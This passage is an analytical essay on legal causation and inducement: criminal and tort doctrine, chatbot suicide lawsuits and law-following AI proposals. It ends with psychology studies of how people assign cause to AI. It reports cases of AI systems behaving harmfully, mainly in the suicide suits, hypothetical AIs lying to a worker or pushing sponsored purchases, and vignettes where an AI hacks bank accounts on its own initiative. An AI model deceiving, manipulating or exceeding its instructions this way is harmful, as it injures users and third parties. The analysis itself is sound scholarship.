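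Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, relies on foreseeability much more widely than criminal law does. Simester gives an example in which an attacker leaves a man unconscious in a dangerous part of a city, and a member of a rival gang finds him and shoots him. The attacker foresaw that this could happen. Under criminal law, he generally would not count as having killed the man, but under tort law he would typically be liable for the death. In an English case from 1948, a decorator who left a house unlocked for two hours had to pay for what a thief stole.

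American courts ask whether the later act was a superseding cause, meaning one that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, says that a third person's act, even a deliberate crime, does not relieve a defendant who was negligent because that act was likely. For example, a hotel that fails to repair its locks can't defend itself by saying that a burglar acted freely, because the locks are meant to keep burglars out.

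By this standard the shopping assistant could cause purchases, since they are the foreseeable and intended result of recommending products. The shop would owe a customer damages only if she also showed that it broke a duty to her, and an honest recommendation usually breaks none. Tort law can define causation broadly because its other requirements exclude most harmless influence, but a rule that only forbids causing people to act has no such requirements.

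Both approaches came up in the Court of Appeal case *R v Wallace* (2018). Berlinah Wallace threw acid over Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. More than a year later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary acts that broke the causal chain. The appeal judges reversed that ruling and said that a jury could find Wallace guilty of murder. The jury acquitted her of murder but convicted her of the acid attack.

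Critics cited in the 2026 *Field* judgment think the appeal ruling in *Wallace* departed from *Kennedy*. Simester's analysis of *R v Blaue* (1975) shows why *Wallace* was difficult. In *Blaue*, a woman bled to death from stab wounds after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Her refusal could not break the chain, because it only allowed the wounds to go on killing her. But Van Dongen, the victim in *Wallace*, died of a lethal injection, so the prosecution had to trace the cause of death through his decision and that of his doctors.

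### Can words alone cause a suicide?

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, Massachusetts courts found that Michelle Carter's words had caused the death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. In July 2014, Roy, who was 18, began a suicide attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. Carter, who was 17, was on the phone from another town and told him to get back in. He did, and died. She did not call anyone for help.

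In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of his own actions when he left the truck, and that Carter's instruction then caused him to return. The judge based the conviction on that instruction rather than on the text messages in which she had encouraged Roy for days. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that she had overpowered the will of a vulnerable person who was close to her.

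The reasoning follows Hart and Honoré in form, using their view that an act done under overwhelming pressure isn't free. But Carter made no threat and was not there, so the courts had to infer the pressure from the relationship, Roy's condition and when she spoke. English judges applying *Kennedy* strictly might have treated Roy's return as his own choice. The evidence for the instruction was also weak. Nobody recorded the call, so the courts relied on a text message Carter later sent to a friend.

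### Is there really a break in the chain?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an essay in *Doing and Deserving* (1970), that people can and do cause one another's voluntary acts. If a manager announces that the office will close at noon and the staff go home, it is natural to say that the announcement caused them to leave, even though nobody forced them. In Feinberg's view, an intervening act tends to break the causal chain when it is unexpected, and the more predictable it is, the weaker the case for saying that it does, whether or not it is voluntary.

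Hart and Honoré could accept the example but dispute the use of the word "cause". They recognised that people act on reasons others give them, but treated this as a separate relationship, described by terms such as "persuade" and "induce". The law has its own rules for people who induce or assist wrongs. This reply preserves the doctrine by narrowing the meaning of "cause", which does not help a drafter who is concerned about persuasion.

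The legal philosopher Michael Moore makes a deeper objection in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). Choices, like other events, have causes, including people's reasons for making them. In a passage Simester quotes, Moore says that choices cannot be "literal fresh causal starts breaking causal chains wherever they intervene". Moore thinks that causal influence comes in degrees and fades with distance. The law may have moral reasons to excuse Kennedy, but it should not treat a free choice as a special break in causation.

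Simester accepts that choices have causes, but for him the important question is whether the particular defendant caused the choice. He compares a person's influence on a free agent to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. The drop starts the ball moving, but so many other currents act on it that where it started soon has no measurable effect on which channel it enters. A threat, however, can make fear dominate the other person's reasoning, and in that case the ball has an engine and cuts through the stream.

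The comparison suits a single remark to a stranger better than it suits a system designed to persuade. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Nobody threatened the readers. Any one reader's choice may still have depended on many other things, but the chatbot's influence had not faded away and was easy to measure across the group.

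Simester also bases the doctrine on a judgment about responsibility. He concedes that free choices are sometimes predictable, and that the law could then trace an indirect causal path through them. He says the law declines to do so because nobody should have the power to deliberately make someone else a criminal. He cites the case of an estate agent who lawfully put up a "for sale" board at a house. A competitor then added a second board, and having two was an offence. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction because he had no control over his competitor. Simester thinks the doctrine has less force in tort, where a defendant pays compensation but does not become a criminal.

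This justification applies only partly to AI systems, because a rule that guides an assistant's conduct does not label anyone a criminal. But Simester's principle still explains why a rule would be strange if any user could put an assistant in breach of it by doing something rash with a harmless answer.

If the doctrine is a judgment about responsibility, it also risks being circular. Simester quotes another scholar's worry that holding people liable because they caused an injury would be a tautology if "caused" already meant that they ought to be liable. "Do not cause others to act" would then mean "do not influence others in ways for which you would be responsible", and someone would still have to specify those ways.

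The cases also concern human beings, so they contain no test for whether a supplier's program chose freely when a purchasing program persuaded it to cut its price. Simester suggests that an agent's responses can be mechanically caused if it cannot reflect on its own reasoning, as with Pavlov's dog. A program that cuts its price whenever a message mentions a cheaper rival would be much like the dog. It is less clear what he would say about a program that weighs the message against its owner's interests and sometimes refuses.

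### The chatbot suicide suits

American courts have begun to hear claims that a chatbot's words caused a death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after talking for months with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company designed a product that fostered dependence in children, and that harm to a child like her son was foreseeable.

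In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those for negligence and defective design. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so her ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether it did.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, deals with causation more directly. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before his death.

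In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, got around its protections and broken terms that barred him from using it without a parent's consent. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The defence based on Raine's earlier history is a but-for argument that he might have died without ChatGPT. The defence based on misuse is that his own conduct was the cause, even if ChatGPT made a difference. Hart and Honoré's doctrine gives this second defence limited support, because it presumes an informed adult of sound mind and Raine was a child in distress. Breaking the terms of service does not show that he was acting freely when he died.

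American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a defendant whose negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide could be liable for the death. In negligence cases, the suicide broke the causal chain if the person could still understand and control the act. A defendant who had intended to cause serious mental distress could be liable even without such an impulse, if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Under that approach, Raine's parents would have reason to present evidence about his state of mind, OpenAI's intentions and what ChatGPT wrote. They have far better records than the Massachusetts courts had in *Carter*, since the conversations survive in writing, but a transcript cannot show what Raine would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

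## How does the law forbid inducing others to act?

Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, a rule against causing others to act would still let a shopping assistant talk a customer into a purchase, as long as it didn't deceive or frighten her. Yet the law punishes people who talk others into crimes and makes people pay compensation for talking others into breaking contracts, mostly without using the verb "cause".

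*Causation in the Law*, a survey by the legal philosopher John Gardner (not Hart and Honoré's book of the same title), lists some verbs the law uses instead, including "permitting", "aiding", "facilitating" and "enabling". Gardner considers a man who pays a killer to shoot his enemy. Lawyers call the killer the principal and the man who hired him an accomplice. If the accomplice has also killed the enemy, it is unclear why the law needs a separate rule for accomplices. If he hasn't, lawyers must explain what connects him to the death.

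### Giving someone a reason to act

Hart and Honoré distinguish physical causation from dealings in which one person gives another a reason to act, such as a threat, a lie, an offer or advice. Someone who bribes or persuades another person is also said to have "procured" the act, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*.

According to Hart and Honoré, when one person leads another to act by words or conduct, the second person understands what the first has said or done, treats it as at least part of the reason for acting, and decides to act only after the first has spoken or acted. The first person also intends the second to act, unless he is only giving advice.

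Proving this link takes different evidence from proving a physical cause. Hart and Honoré thought that every instance of causation must fit some general pattern, even a rough one with exceptions, a view that Steward calls generalism. A cigarette can cause a fire in dry bracken partly because lit cigarettes tend to do so. Acting for a reason requires no such pattern. A customer may truthfully say that she bought a blender because the assistant mentioned its guarantee, even if most customers ignore guarantees. A randomised trial that measures customers' average response doesn't show what this customer took into account.

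A reason, such as someone's advice, can also contribute to a decision without passing the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by Honoré, observes that people often decide for several reasons at once, and nobody may be able to tell whether they would have decided differently without one of them. In the example shop, 740 purchases followed a recommendation and 100 depended on it. A rule covering every purchase for which the recommendation was one of the customer's reasons could cover far more than 100. It could also cover fewer, because a recommendation sometimes makes a difference just by reminding a customer that a product exists, without being a reason to buy it.

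Such a reminder gives the customer an opportunity to buy rather than a reason. Gardner's survey suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they only give them an opportunity. A drafter could use this distinction to treat a sales pitch more strictly than a plain list of products.

All of this is hard to apply when the other agent is a program. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, argues that experimental science cannot detect reasons, because it studies things such as brains and genes, which do not act for reasons. An engineer can change a message and measure how a supplier's program responds. To call the message one of the program's reasons, she would also have to show that the program can act for reasons, and nobody has settled how to do that.

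### Four legal devices

English and American law have four main devices for holding one person liable for getting, helping or urging another to do wrong.

| Device | What the first person does | What the first person must know or intend | Contribution to the other person's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | Uses a deceived or incapable person to carry out a crime | Whatever the crime itself requires | Must bring the act about |
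| Complicity | Helps or encourages a crime that somebody else commits | Usually an intention to help or encourage it; some courts accept knowledge | Some contribution, which need not be decisive |
| Solicitation and encouragement | Asks or urges somebody to commit a crime; the English offences also cover help | A purpose of promoting the crime, or in one English version a belief that it will happen | None |
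| Inducing breach of contract | Persuades somebody to break a contract, or procures the breach in another way | Knowledge that the act will break the contract, and an intention to bring it about | Enough participation to make the person an accessory |

### Using a person as an instrument

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse some poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, though she had not given the baby the poison herself or planned for the child to do so. Lawyers call the nurse or the child in such a case an "innocent agent", a different sense of "agent" from the one in "AI agent".

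This device is consistent with Hart and Honoré's doctrine, because a deceived person's act was never fully informed. Gardner's survey explains that criminal courts treat a person who hypnotises, drugs or deceives someone else into doing harm like a person who sets a spring-gun, a gun that fires when a victim touches a wire. In both cases, the harm counts as the doing of the person who set it in motion. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, offers a reason why people who intend a result need not be excused because it came about in an unlikely way. A person who aims at a death already has enough reason to stop, however unlikely the way it comes about.

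The device works well when an AI system deceives a human. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a warehouse worker that the owner of a parcel wants a stranger to have it, and the worker hands it over. The worker has not committed theft. A court would treat a human who told that lie as the thief, and a rule for AI systems could classify the assistant's conduct the same way, even though no court can convict the assistant.

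Innocent agency applies too broadly when the other agent is a program, because a program cannot commit a crime and so every program would be an innocent agent. If a purchasing program persuaded a supplier's program to release goods without payment, the purchasing program would count as having taken the goods itself. That seems wrong if the supplier's program weighs requests and often refuses them, because the law reserves this treatment for cases where somebody has bypassed another person's agency.

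### Helping and encouraging a crime

Most people who help with crimes are not dealing with innocent agents. A getaway driver, for example, helps a robber who knows what he is doing. Sanford Kadish's "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985) explains why the driver is liable. Criminal law usually connects a person to a harm by asking whether he caused it. But it also treats human choices differently from other events. As Kadish puts it in *Reckless Complicity* (1997), "human actions cause, they are not caused". On this view the driver did not cause the robbery, because the robber chose to commit it. The law instead holds the driver liable because he intentionally helped with the robbery and the robber then committed it.

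This explains why the helper's intention matters so much. In one of Kadish's examples, a bedridden employee gives a known burglar the combination to his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The employee knows there is a serious risk that the burglar will go back and steal the contents. If that happens, the employee is generally not an accomplice, because he did not intend the burglary. The law is stricter about harms people cause directly. If he had taken a similar risk with a fire and somebody had died, he could have been guilty of manslaughter.

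Kadish did not find this difference rationally convincing. He thought it came from a deep-rooted habit of seeing human actions as unlike anything else in nature. He also doubted that punishing reckless help would endanger ordinary business much more than punishing recklessly caused harm does. He still opposed a general law against reckless help, because he thought America already overused its criminal law. Some states have narrower laws. New York's separate crime of facilitation covers a person who provides the means or opportunity for a felony while "believing it probable" that he is helping someone who intends to commit a crime.

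An accomplice's help doesn't have to be decisive. The leading American case, *State v. Tally* (1894), involved John Tally, an Alabama judge whose wife's sister had had an affair with R.C. Ross. Four of her relatives, the Skeltons, rode after Ross with guns, and one of Ross's relatives telegraphed a warning to Stevenson, the town he was heading for. Past Paper Hero's *State ex rel. Martin v. Tally*, a study guide to the case, says Tally then telegraphed the operator there, telling him not to let Ross escape. The Skeltons killed Ross in Stevenson.

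The defence argued that the telegram contributed nothing to the killing, since the Skeltons had neither asked for it nor known about it. The Alabama Supreme Court found Tally guilty and removed him from office. It held that help is enough if it makes the crime easier, even if the victim would almost certainly have died without that help. The telegram did have to help in some way, and it was sufficient that Ross had lost a chance to hear the warning.

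Scholars disagree about whether this kind of help is causal. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call it causal. Gardner thinks that helping and encouraging contribute causally to a crime without causing it. If a killer buys a gun from one dealer when he could have bought one from another, the sale still affects which gun he fires. *Novus Actus and Beyond* also allows that an accomplice's influence may be causal. If it is, complicity replaces the ordinary rules on causation instead of filling a gap in them. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that a particular accomplice need not have contributed at all, if the help could have contributed. *The Contribution of Complicity* would require a significant contribution from helpers and apply the but-for test only to people who procure a crime.

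These positions differ in what an investigator of an AI system would have to prove. Under the but-for test, she would have to estimate what a user would have done without the assistant's answer. Under *Tally*, she could rely on a transcript and evidence that the user had used the answer. On Kutz's view, she would only have to show that the answer could have helped.

A rule this broad would need some lower limit, because nearly any answer can help somebody do something. Kadish gives the example of a person who shows an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, once proposed punishing knowing help only when it "substantially facilitates" the crime. They were concerned about help the offender could easily have got elsewhere. The same limit could protect an assistant that repeats what any hardware shop would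 explain about locks.

The requirement of intention separates an accomplice from a locksmith who unknowingly teaches a burglar. It is much harder to apply to an AI assistant, because courts have no agreed way to decide what an AI system intends. When the other agent is a program, there is also no principal offender. The program cannot commit a crime, so the acting agent has no crime to be an accomplice to.

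### Urging that nobody follows

Solicitation is a crime whether or not it causes anyone to act. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by commanding, encouraging or requesting someone to commit a crime, with the purpose of promoting that crime. The solicitor is guilty even if the other person refuses or never receives the message. England's Serious Crime Act 2007 similarly covers acts capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit it. One version of the offence requires an intention to encourage or assist, and another requires a belief that the offence will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it. Lawyers call these offences inchoate, meaning incomplete, and the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* distinguishes them from secondary liability, the English term for complicity.

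This device requires the least evidence about the other agent. An auditor could read an assistant's messages and check whether it urged a particular act, without knowing what a customer would otherwise have done or whether a supplier's program makes choices. She would still need some substitute for purpose or belief, perhaps the instructions the company gave the assistant.

A rule based on solicitation would treat an appeal that everyone ignored the same as one that thousands followed. That is reasonable for an assistant that urges people to commit fraud, since the company should stop it before it succeeds. But the rule would miss influence that involves no urging, such as when an assistant puts sponsored books at the top of a list.

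### Persuading someone to break a contract

In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), the court allowed a claim against a person who procures a breach of contract. The opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, but Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, persuaded her to perform for him instead. Wagner had chosen freely, but this did not protect Gye from Lumley's claim. Steamship Mutual's *OBG Ltd and another v Allan and others* (2007) places the case at the start of a line of disputes over the economic torts.

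The House of Lords reviewed the tort in 2007, in *OBG Ltd and another v Allan and Others*. Lord Hoffmann traced *Lumley* to a general principle that someone who procures another person's wrong is liable as an accessory. The defendant is therefore liable only if the other party commits a breach, but the persuasion itself doesn't have to be unlawful.

The defendant must also know that the act will break the contract. Estates Gazette's *Mainstream Properties Ltd v Young and others*, a report on one of the appeals in *OBG*, explains that it is not enough that he should have known, although a conscious decision not to ask can count as knowledge. In that appeal, two employees of a property company diverted a development deal to themselves, and an investor financed them. He had asked whether the deal might conflict with their duties, and they had falsely assured him that it did not. The Lords held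 that he was not liable.

*OBG* drew its test of participation from *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), a case about a twin-deck tape recorder that made it easy to copy music illegally. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had not procured its customers' copying by selling and advertising the machine, because the customers decided for themselves how to use it. An assistant that explains how contracts end would be like Amstrad, but one that urged a particular supplier to abandon a particular customer would be more like Gye.

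This tort works better between programs than complicity does. Suppose a purchasing program persuades a supplier's program to sell it goods that the supplier has already promised to another buyer. The supplier is a company, and it has broken its contract whether or not its program made a free choice. But if the purchasing program had read about the earlier promise and no employee had, a court would have to decide whether the purchasing company knew of it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between automated systems, most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That software was deterministic and did what he had written, so their answer gives little help with a learned policy.

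If the purchasing program only persuaded the supplier's program to lower its price, there would be no breach and so no claim. The criminal devices have a similar limit, since each depends on an actual or intended crime. None of the four forbids persuading somebody to do something lawful. A company that wants to stop its assistant from pushing customers into ordinary purchases therefore cannot simply replace "cause" with "induce". It must also list the acts the assistant may not induce or, as the EU's AI Act does, the techniques it may not use.

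### Proposals for AI agents that follow the law

Courts apply these devices to people and companies, which can own property and pay damages. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the common-law sense, meaning parties with authority to act for somebody else. Companies cannot easily exploit this gap. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats this argument as an attempt to avoid liability, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it in 2024.

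O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyses the proposal, explains its basis in the law on human agents. Employees must obey the law whatever their employer wants, which stops employers from profiting by sending others to break it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that an AI agent's behaviour can comply with or violate the law whatever the agent's legal status. Its example is a company whose founder gives AI agents their first instructions and then leaves them to run the business unsupervised.

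A purchasing program built on this principle could follow the rule in *Lumley* fairly easily by no longer trying to persuade a supplier once it learned that the sale would break a contract. It could otherwise bargain freely. The law of complicity would be harder to follow, because whether help is lawful can depend on the helper's purpose. The program would have to identify its own purpose, or its developers would have to replace that part of the law with a condition the program could check.

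Somebody must also pay when the program gets this wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two models of liability from the work of Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties every AI agent to a legally responsible human, and the other makes the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay damages. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents would need a system of identification and registration, which does not yet exist.

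*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* reports that the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should "ascribe intentions to AI programs", including an intention to produce the foreseeable results of their actions. When a program causes harm directly, courts would then not have to decide what it actually intended. But applying this rule to complicity would remove most of the protection that the requirement of intention gives to ordinary help. An assistant that answers thousands of questions about locks can foresee that some of the people asking are burglars, so it would count as intending their burglaries.

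The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness suggests a narrower test. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A court could judge an AI agent's answer about locks by how likely it was to help a burglar and how useful it was to everyone else. The court would still have to drop the word "consciously" or decide what it means for a program.

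## Do people judge an AI's part in a chain of events as they judge a person's?

Hart and Honoré based their doctrine on how people ordinarily talk about causes, and judges often appeal to ordinary usage too. In a 1942 English case, Lord Wright told courts to understand causation as "the man in the street" would. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) quotes him and the US Supreme Court, which has also relied on the common understanding of causation. Psychologists can test what that understanding is, and have begun to test how people apply it to AI systems.

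### Earlier experiments on human agents

In most of these experiments, participants read a short story, called a vignette, and judge who caused the outcome. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) used sequences of events that ended badly. People rated an action as more causal if it was intentional or its result was foreseeable, which fits Hart and Honoré's emphasis on deliberate and informed acts.

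People also favour the latest cause. In an experiment in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014), two colleagues, Alice and Zoe, logged in to a central computer that sent an empty email whenever two people used it at once. When they logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said both had caused the email. When Zoe logged in after Alice, only 42.5% said so, and 40% named Zoe alone. This preference for the later person almost disappeared if only the earlier one had broken a company rule, even though the rule was about answering the phone.

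In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied people who told others to do harm. Participants generally considered the person who carried out the harm more of a cause than the person who instigated it.

### The hacked bank accounts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which somebody hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without that agent's contribution, a graded version of the but-for test.

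In Study 1, a user called Henry Brown asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and gave Brown 42. They also blamed the AI more than Brown (78 versus 45).

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to hack the bank, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. When he asked only for money, as in Study 1, they rated the AI as more of a cause, by 80 to 51. In another version, Brown mentioned that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI itself decided to seek money and influence. Participants rated the AI 78 and Brown 48, so letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no significant difference.

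Carro and Lagnado think the AI's autonomy explains this pattern. But Brown's intentions changed too. He meant to steal when he ordered the hacking, whereas he had no criminal purpose when he asked for money. Either his innocence or the AI's freedom to choose could have lowered his rating from 82 to 51. Separating the two would require a story in which Brown hopes for a theft but leaves the choice to the AI.

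Study 3 swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, participants rated him more causal, by about 83 to 57. When the AI told him only to generate money and he chose the crime, the gap grew to about 92 to 25. The table sets these results beside those of Study 2 to compare a person and an AI in the same role. (Some figures differ by a point or two from those above because the paper reports slightly different averages in two places.)

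| Role in the story | Causal rating of a person | Causal rating of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other agent to hack the bank | 82 | 56 |
| Tells the other agent only to generate money | 51 | 27 |
| Hacks the bank on instruction | 84 | 62 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 93 | 80 |

Participants rated the AI between 13 and 26 points lower than the human in every role. When the AI gave the instruction, a person who could have refused carried it out, whereas the human's instruction went to an AI that might have had little choice. Hart and Honoré's doctrine predicts a lower rating for anyone whose instruction a free adult carries out. The AI instructor's lower rating could therefore reflect either the person's free choice or a general reluctance to treat AI systems as causes. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a version in which one human instructs another.

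The but-for ratings help to rule out the explanation that participants gave the AI a lower causal rating because they thought its instructions had less effect. Participants did not judge the theft significantly more likely to happen without an AI instructor than without a human one. When the AI named the crime, they also considered its instruction about as necessary as Brown's hacking.

### Developers and systems with several parts

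Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite finding in tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. Participants gave Brown a causal rating of 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54. In the other version, Brown asked only for money and went shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had failed to test the system properly. Here the developer received 82, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Brown's rating was 13 points lower than in the corresponding story without a developer, even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. A careless developer therefore seems to reduce the user's responsibility more than the AI's.

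Study 5 divided the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which carried them out. When Brown ordered the crime, the ratings were 89 for Brown, 52 for the model and 57 for the tool. When he asked only for money and the model directed the tool to hack the bank, the ratings were 25 for Brown, 69 for the model and 78 for the tool. Dividing the AI halved Brown's rating in this second case, from 51 to 25, although he did the same thing in both versions.

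Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69, but the 69 applies only to the language model. The tool was rated 78, close to the undivided system's 80.

### What the vignettes can't show

These results suggest a risk in using the causal intuitions of jurors, auditors or paid raters to enforce a ban on causing people to act. They may give an AI that prompts a person to do something a low causal rating because the person acted last and could have refused. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn that prompting people is usually safe.

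The evidence for this comes from one kind of story, though. The vignettes state as fact that an instruction triggered the hacking, and they describe who decided what. In a real dispute, such as the Raine family's suit against OpenAI, the two sides disagree about what caused the harm and who was responsible for which decisions. The AI in Study 3 gave a single instruction, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. The Study 3 AI was also raising money for its own political campaign, which some participants may have found hard to take seriously. And an online questionnaire doesn't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear evidence, receive directions from a judge and argue with one another before they decide.

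It also matters that Brown committed a crime. If an assistant used a forbidden trick to sell a customer a blender, only the assistant would have broken a rule. The experiment by Reuter and colleagues suggests that people would then be much less inclined to pick the customer merely because she acted last. People may therefore underrate an AI's part mainly when it prompts somebody to do wrong, though the bank stories can't confirm this.

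### Can an AI's response be voluntary?

Court cases about people don't settle whether an AI system can act voluntarily. The only direct evidence on how people judge one AI instructing another comes from Study 5, in which a language model directed a tool. Participants rated the tool 10 points more causal than the model when Brown had asked only for money. When he had ordered the crime, the 5-point difference was not significant. Both gaps are much smaller than the 26 points between Brown and the AI that told him to hack the bank. People may have thought the tool broke the causal chain less completely than a person would, but these were different stories with different participants, and the tool belonged to the same system as the model.

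Carro and Lagnado suggest that an intermediate agent without discretion is like a mechanism that passes on the influence of whoever started it. If the intermediate agent can depart from its instructions, the earlier agent's influence is less reliable, so people attribute more of the outcome to the intermediate agent.

Research on moving objects gives some evidence that people judge an agent's causal role partly by what else it could have done. In *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*, Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips showed participants animations of one ball hitting another on a billiard table. Participants saw balls that moved as if they had goals as much more alive, but did not rate them as more causal when the collisions and the alternatives were the same. In a second experiment, a ball struck another that was already rolling towards a tower of blocks. Participants rated the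 first ball as more causal if they had earlier watched it chase and play with another ball than if they had seen it just bounce around, although the final clip was identical. Their answers about what would have happened without the first ball helped to explain the difference. If people judge AI systems similarly, whether a system seems able to act otherwise will affect their judgements more than how lifelike it seems.

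If a supplier's program cuts its price after receiving a message from a purchasing program, an investigator could check whether the message was true and whether the supplier's program had the relevant facts, which covers most of what "informed" requires. She could also check whether the program had permission to refuse and whether it had refused similar requests. But a spam filter also rejects some messages, and few people would call its decisions voluntary, so the ability to refuse is at most necessary for a decision to be voluntary, not sufficient.

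A drafter therefore has to choose a convention, and both obvious ones have problems. If an AI's response never counts as voluntary, the purchasing program is responsible when the supplier's program makes a foolish price cut, even if the purchasing program only quoted a rival's price accurately. If a response counts as voluntary whenever the program could have refused, a company can shield its planning software from responsibility by having a separate program carry out the plans. The drafter could close that loophole by treating all the programs that one company runs as a single agent and asking about voluntariness only when an instruction passes from one company to another. The convention would still need a test for whether the supplier's program acted voluntarily.

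### Why rule-breakers seem more causal

People's causal judgments also depend on who broke a rule. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) discuss an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to take a message but has no pens left. On average, participants agreed that Smith had caused the problem (5.2 on a seven-point scale) and disagreed that the assistant had, even though both had taken a pen and the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone.

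Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful. A student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only her drinking is worth thinking about. When people call something a cause, they pick out what somebody should change. In the office, the sensible remedy is to make the professor obey the rule.

This defence works less well when the broken rule has nothing to do with the harm. Güver and Kneer tested such rules in five experiments with 2,688 participants. In one story, Mark smokes at a music festival, and his cigarette ignites coloured powder that a woman running the stage effects has launched over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. Participants rated Mark as much more of a cause of the fire if the festival had banned smoking. But they also rated him as more of a cause if he had broken a dress code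 or refused to wear a green cap for a world record attempt.

Other participants read two versions side by side, one with a rule and one without. The effect of the dress code and the cap almost vanished, and more than 70% of people gave identical causal ratings in both versions. The comparison apparently convinced them that the cap was irrelevant. Güver and Kneer conclude that the original effect was a bias, in which people want to blame a rule-breaker and exaggerate his causal role to justify blaming him. The effect of the smoking ban also shrank but remained substantial, and they leave open whether the remaining effect is a mistake.

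Neither group of researchers studied AI systems, but people can see even animated balls as breaking rules. In a third experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues, participants rated a ball as more of a cause of a tower's collapse if they had learned that its job was to protect the tower. An AI assistant that ignored its shop's limit on answer length might likewise seem more responsible for a purchase, whether or not the extra words affected the customer.

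### The danger of circularity

This habit creates a problem for a rule that forbids an AI to cause people to act. An auditor must decide whether the assistant caused the purchase to decide whether it broke the rule, but her view of what caused the purchase may depend on whether she thinks the assistant broke a rule.

Suppose two auditors read the same conversation, in which an assistant praises a blender and the customer buys it. One auditor assumes that assistants may praise products, so she sees nothing unusual, attributes the purchase to the customer and concludes that the assistant complied. The other assumes that praise is forbidden, so he sees the assistant's conduct as the cause and finds a violation. Each verdict is consistent and supports the assumption that led to it, and the auditors can't tell from the text of the rule which of them is wrong.

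How serious this is depends on why people call rule-breakers causes. If they do so out of bias, the auditors are making an error that a better procedure could reduce. But some psychologists think the ordinary word "cause" partly means "is responsible for", or that people sometimes hear it that way. The wording of the rule would then be circular, much like the tautology that worried the scholar whom Simester quotes. Replacing the auditors with a formal model might not help, because some models also use a judgment about what is normal to select causes.

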